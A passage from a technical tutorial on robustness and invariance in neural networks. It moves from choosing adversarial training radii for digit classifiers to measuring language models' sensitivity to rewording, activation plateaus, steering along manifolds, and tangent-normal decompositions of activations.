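| Both at once | 54.6 percent | 32.8 percent | 53.7 percent |
| Rotated images, then both with rising difficulty | 66.6 percent | 37.2 percent | 63.0 percent |

Training for the two properties in sequence erased the one learned first. Training for both at once preserved some of each but greatly reduced ordinary accuracy. The last row shows the results of a curriculum that widened the rotations and enlarged the attacks in three stages. The curriculum improved on simultaneous training in every column but remained well below the specialised networks.

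*A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also found that joint training fell short of specialised models in all but one of its settings. But *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) reports that networks with rotation- and scale-equivariant layers withstood pixel attacks better than standard networks, without adversarial training. When the input to a rotation-equivariant layer is rotated, its output rotates correspondingly, so the layer keeps information about orientation. Kamath and colleagues also used equivariant layers, but saw robustness fall as the range of rotations used in training widened. This loss of robustness may therefore come more from forcing the network's final answer to ignore large rotations than from the layers themselves.

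Spatial robustness conflicts less with ordinary accuracy. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that penalising the response to the worst small rotation or shift improved both. For a mail sorter, this is a reason to train for only the 15 degrees of rotation in the specification.

### A procedure for stopping

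The following procedure uses human labels to limit how much robustness to impose, and on-manifold sensitivity as a warning sign. The numbers are invented for an example in which a digit classifier is adversarially trained with a limit on the total length of each perturbation.

1. **Estimate the smallest label-changing distance.** Find close pairs of images from different classes, then have people edit images towards the other class until most readers change their label. Clean data alone can give too large a distance, as MNIST did. Suppose the shortest successful edit among 200 digits has length 2.5. A more skilful editor might have found a shorter one, so set the ceiling lower, at 2.0.
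2. **Fix everything else.** Use the same augmentation, network and training time at every strength, and repeat each run with several random starting weights. Otherwise, a fall in on-manifold sensitivity might come from the augmentation.
3. **Sweep the radius, including 0.** At each value, measure both sensitivities and accuracy on digits by new writers. Check resistance with a strong attack, and test agreement with people on the edited digits from the first step.
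4. **Plot the results and stop before on-manifold sensitivity drops.** Choose the largest radius below the ceiling at which on-manifold sensitivity and accuracy are still within the normal variation between runs, or within a loss agreed beforehand.

| Radius | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Agreement on edited digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 99.2 percent | 72 percent |
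| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 99.2 percent | 72 percent |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 99.1 percent | 70 percent |
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 99.0 percent | 69 percent |
| 2.0 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 98.2 percent | 55 percent |
| 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 94.5 percent | 21 percent |

Suppose repeated runs differ by about 0.01 in sensitivity and 3 points in agreement, and the developer accepts a loss of 0.2 points in accuracy. The developer would then choose a radius of 1.5, although the ceiling alone would allow 2.0. Up to 1.5, off-manifold sensitivity falls by 80 percent with almost no loss on the other measures. The next step lowers it by only another 0.02 and worsens on-manifold sensitivity by 0.06, accuracy by 0.8 points and agreement by 14 points.

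A fall in on-manifold sensitivity is not always bad, since a network that sorts mail should ignore slant. Measuring the response to slant and stroke width separately from the response to changes that lead towards another digit can show whether the fall is harmful. If only the first response has fallen, and accuracy and agreement have held, the network has gained invariance that is useful for sorting mail. Someone training a network to examine handwriting would have to stop increasing robustness if either response fell, because slant and stroke width help identify the writer.

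*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) observes that researchers have mostly picked perturbation sizes arbitrarily for each data set. It proposes choosing the radius ε at which attacks reach a target success rate, defined as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to ordinary accuracy. For example, a model with 98 percent ordinary accuracy and 49 percent accuracy under attack has a rate of 0.5. This method makes tests comparably difficult, but the radius it selects depends on the model's errors and not on human labels, so it can exceed the ceiling those labels set.

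The other alternative gives each training example its own radius. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes two methods that do this, so that examples close to the decision boundary do not get the same radius as the rest. This suits digits, because a clear 0 can tolerate a larger change than a 7 that nearly looks like a 1. However, the decision boundary is only the current network's, so the human edits are still needed to check where the labels really change.

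Training with random noise can make the mail sorter resist the speckle in its specification, and adversarial training at the chosen radius of 1.5 can make it resist an attacker. The speckle has a typical size of 0.28 per pixel, or a length of about 7.8. The adversarial radius can be much smaller because random speckle almost never points towards another digit, while an attacker can choose exactly that direction. If the specification required resistance to an attacker at 7.8, no training method could meet it without misreading some digits.

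## Applying the distinction to language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and every layer then computes a new vector for each position. These vectors are the model's representations, and researchers usually call them activations. The model predicts the next token from the activation at the last position.

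A word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so small noise has to be added to the embeddings or to the activations of a later layer. The relevant manifold is then the set of activations that real text produces. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) point out in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that the set of possible prompts is countable. The activations therefore form a set of separate points, and a smooth surface through them is only an approximation. The paper also builds on an earlier proof that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same activation. Activations therefore can't be perfectly invariant to wording, but one can measure how far they move when the wording changes.

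### Building a set of wordings

One request worded in several ways is the text equivalent of a 7 in several people's handwriting. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) generate sets of these rewordings by varying four things.

| What varies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Wording | Active or passive voice, politeness |
| Names and units | A different name, half an hour for 30 minutes |
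| Tone and context | The same problem as a chef or a detective might put it |
| Structure | Order of the information, layout |

To cover register and language, one would add formal and casual versions, and translations that a bilingual reader has checked.

A rewording can change the meaning, so each one needs checking before it is used to test a model. Thakur and colleagues had another model judge whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. The check accepts "half an hour" for "30 minutes" but rejects "72 hours" for "8 days". *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also filters out rewordings that add or remove a requirement. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), either of two judges could reject a rewording, and 262 of 285 passed.

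Simple automatic checks catch other errors. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) check that both versions of an instruction allow the same answers and that "yes" means the same thing in each. They had withdrawn an earlier version of their benchmark in which one instruction reversed yes and no, which made every model look less consistent than it was.

People should also check a sample of the rewordings. In one example from Thakur and colleagues, the problem is to find the total thickness of four books. After a rewording split the problem into several questions, the model's answer was that it had too little information. The abridged version in the paper includes none of the thicknesses, so that answer may have been right.

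### Measuring the spread

The scatter ratio works for text if each request counts as a class.

1. Collect many requests, each with several accepted wordings, and end every prompt with the same few tokens. Otherwise the last activation may differ only because one version ends in a question mark.
2. Record the activation at the last position in every layer.
3. In each layer, divide the scatter among wordings of the same request by the scatter among requests.
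4. Collect at least two answers to each wording, and compare agreement between wordings with agreement between repeats of the same wording.

The repeats are necessary because many models give varying answers to an identical prompt. If a model gives the same answer on 96 percent of repeats and 88 percent of rewordings, rewording lowers agreement by 8 percentage points. Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret this difference when agreement on repeats is below 90 percent, because an inconsistent model has less agreement to lose and can look insensitive to wording. They applied the method to 25 models that grade other models' output, and rewording reduced agreement on all four grading tasks. The reduction was greatest when the models rated coherence from 1 to 5.

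*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) splits the variance of correct and incorrect answers into a part due to wording and a part due to question difficulty. If pᵢ is the share of wordings of question i that a model answers correctly, the wording part is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the difficulty part is the variance of pᵢ across questions. For three questions with shares of 1, 0.5 and 0, these are 0.083 and 0.167, so wording accounts for a third of the total.

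### How much wording and format change the answers

Romanou and colleagues made the broadest recent study, with more than 1,800 test runs on eight benchmarks. They changed questions in ways that should not alter the correct answer, and 99.8 percent of the altered questions they checked kept all the crucial information. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percent, under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

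| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion weights | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

A single change altered the relative ranking of models in 63 percent of cases. Wording and format accounted for up to half of a model's variance, though this is an upper bound because each prompt ran only once. Paraphrasing had a small effect, but this may understate how sensitive the models are to it. Another language model wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues suggest that it may have made the questions more standard and therefore easier.

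Typing errors occur in genuine messages, so for most purposes they are within-class variation, even though they look like noise. Stray quotation marks around a prompt are harder to classify, like mild blur in a photograph, so the specification has to define their category.

Worst-case accuracy across rewordings is much lower than average accuracy. Thakur and colleagues tested eight open-weight models with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, solved 93.4 percent of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, 99.2 percent in at least one wording, and only 38.2 percent in every wording. The last figure depends heavily on the number of rewordings. If each of 20 rewordings independently had a 5 percent chance of causing an error, a model would solve only 36 percent of problems in all 20.

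Some studies found little sensitivity to changes in the prompt. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), adding an expert persona or a fixed format to the prompt changed the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by no more than 2 points on 1,037 law school admission questions. The questions themselves stayed the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reworded questions about whom or what to protect and found no reliable shift in four models' choices.

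Newer models' responses to open-ended requests can still vary with wording. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to imagine an alien creature and scored the novelty of the results. Across six wordings, the average score ranged from 2.1 to 5.1 for GPT-6 Astra and from 3.8 to 6.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. With ten responses per wording, some of this variation is chance. But all four models tested scored higher when the request said "organism" than on the original prompt. That wording may change the meaning, since "organism" includes microbes, which few people would call creatures.

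Choosing a better prompt solves only part of the problem, because a wording that helps with one question may hurt with another. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) attributes 54 percent of the variability on individual examples to the interaction between wording and example. Training on several wordings at once also creates conflicts. For 57 percent of the trainable weights, at least two wordings pushed the weight in opposite directions. Methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variance per example when Sadrieh trained all the weights, with little loss of accuracy. Methods that make the activations or answers for different wordings more similar, much like training on paired views, did not reliably reduce this variance.

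### How far an activation can move

To test off-manifold robustness, one changes an activation inside the model and lets the remaining layers run. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotate the activation a by an angle α towards a chosen direction:

a(α) = cos(α)·a + sin(α)·‖a‖·u,

where u has length 1 and is at right angles to a. The activation keeps its length, and the same angle gives the same size of change in every direction. A rotation of 30 degrees moves the activation by about half its length.

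Researchers rotated the activations at an early layer of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, and measured the change near the last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect. This flat region, called an activation plateau, ended at different angles in different directions. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, directions for wealth and gender had more effect than random ones at every angle, for most of the 30 prompts tested. The researchers computed the wealth and gender directions from pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home".

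In 2024, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* reported that moving towards another real activation changed the output sooner than moving towards a random one. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) criticised this kind of comparison because a step from x to y is y − x, which subtracts x as well as adding y. Using the difference between two other real activations as the direction avoids this problem.

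Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether an equal mixture of two directions ends the plateau as easily as either direction alone. They summarised the result with an exponent, which is 2 when the mixture is just as effective. The exponent averaged 2.03 for random directions, 2.05 for differences between real activations (averaged over 30 random pairs of texts), and 2.42 for directions representing specific concepts, languages and registers. At 2.4, the mixture has to move the activation only about 6 percent further, so the meaningful directions are slightly more effective alone than mixed. The exponent doesn't show whether real differences have more effect than random noise, because the calculation removes the model's sensitivity to each individual direction.

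Adding a real difference to an unrelated activation can also leave the manifold. *Activation plateaus where and how they emerge* (2025) avoids this at both ends of its path by moving gradually between the activations of two texts that differ only in the last token. In GPT-2 Large, the output often stayed almost constant along the path, switched abruptly, then stayed almost constant again. The Jacobian was largest at the switch. The effect sharpened with each further layer and disappeared when the researchers froze the MLP blocks. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) had already found that such stable regions become more defined with training and model size.

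Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret their results as error correction that protects meaningful directions. They acknowledge that later layers may instead push small off-manifold perturbations back towards the manifold. Their experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

One can compare invariance and robustness in the same model by perturbing an activation by equal lengths in a random direction, towards the activation of a paraphrase, and towards the activation of a different request. A model that is both robust and invariant should respond weakly to the random and paraphrase perturbations and strongly to the perturbation towards a different request.

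### Whether steering leaves the manifold

Steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it refuse fewer requests. Mishra and colleagues proved that, under technical assumptions, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt can produce. This alone doesn't show that steering goes far from the manifold, because prompts can produce only countably many activations, and a random nudge of any size would almost surely miss them all. Their experiments on three models are more informative, because an algorithm that recovers prompts from ordinary activations found no close match for the steered ones. A prompt could still produce similar behaviour through different activations.

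In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering along straight lines with steering along a curve fitted to the model's activations. When Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, its activations for the seven possible answers form a loop. On a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the centre, far from any day. For each method, they added up how far the model's answer probabilities differed from those it gives without steering.

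| Task | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Straight-line steering made the probability jump between non-adjacent days and sometimes raised the probability of unrelated words. Steering along the curve moved the probability through the days in order. The curve is easy to fit because these concepts have a known order, so the result may not extend to a quality such as honesty.

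*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that too small a steering step leaves the behaviour unchanged and too large a step makes the output incoherent, but it presents leaving the manifold as one of several hypotheses. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model that validity falls as the activation moves away from the manifold, so it is not independent evidence that this happens.

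### Tangent and normal parts of an activation

Mackey and colleagues used tangent spaces to test the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation is a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights. The activation for "Paris", for example, might combine vectors for France, capital cities and art. Under this hypothesis, making one of these concepts stronger or weaker keeps the activation on the manifold, so each concept vector is tangent to the manifold, and so is their sum, the activation itself. If the days of the week instead lie on a circle around zero, the activation for each day is entirely normal (at right angles) to the circle.

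Splitting an activation into tangent and normal parts should therefore roughly separate concepts stored as directions from those stored on curves. Mackey and colleagues confirmed this in a small network that added numbers modulo 53 and also reconstructed a list of numbers. Keeping only the tangent part preserved reconstruction but reduced addition accuracy to chance, while keeping only the normal part preserved addition but damaged reconstruction.

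They then studied three language models. They estimated tangent directions from the nearest neighbours of each token's embedding and used the Jacobian to carry those directions to later layers. To read an activation, they multiplied it by the average Jacobian from its layer to the last one and ranked tokens by how strongly the result favoured them. They looked for expected words, such as the unstated middle step of a two-step question. The table gives the expected word's typical rank, where lower is better.

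| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 462 | 137 | 9,609 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 251 | 170 | 528 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 24 | 19 | 279 |

Most of the readable information was in the tangent part. Arithmetic in OLMo was an exception, where the normal part did better than the whole activation. However, the tangent estimates for OLMo are doubtful because they hardly overlapped with those from local PCA.

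The Jacobian gave the opposite result. When Mackey and colleagues kept only the tangent part of the Jacobian before averaging, the readout became much worse, so the readout had depended on the response in normal directions. This is partly because tangent directions differ from one activation to the next, and in the middle and later layers their contributions largely cancelled in the average. By their theorem, someone could in principle alter this readout without changing the model's outputs on real text.

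A measure of sensitivity should therefore square the response at each activation before averaging. At individual activations, the sizes of the tangent and normal parts of the Jacobian were roughly proportional to their numbers of dimensions. If the tangent estimates are right, these models were about as sensitive in a typical normal direction as in a typical tangent direction.

### Keeping style, layer by layer

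An assistant should give the same facts whether a question is phrased formally or casually, but it should usually answer in the user's language and register. The specification therefore has to list register under "ignore" for the content of the answer and under "keep" for its style. Tests also have to compare the facts separately from the language and tone.

The effect of wording also varies between layers, so a single average over layers would hide the pattern. *TokDrift* (2025) changed the names and spacing in code without changing what the code does, and compared a Qwen model's activations before and after. The similarity between the two sets of activations was almost 0 in the first layer, rose to a stable level in the middle layers and fell again in the last. In examples from *Hallucination-R1* (2026), rewording a factual question moved the model towards a wrong answer only in the later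 layers.

Similar activations don't guarantee similar answers either. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-3B five wordings of a counting task whose answer was 10. For two of them, the activation entering a late layer read as "10", but the model answered 14 to one and 10 to the other.

Suppose a style probe identifies a message's register with 95 percent accuracy in three layers and 50 percent, no better than guessing, in a fourth. The 84 percent average obscures the fourth layer's result and suggests that the model keeps register throughout. The assistant may still answer in the right register, because later layers can recover it from other positions in the text. But a program that summarizes the message using only the fourth layer's last activation would probably lose the register.
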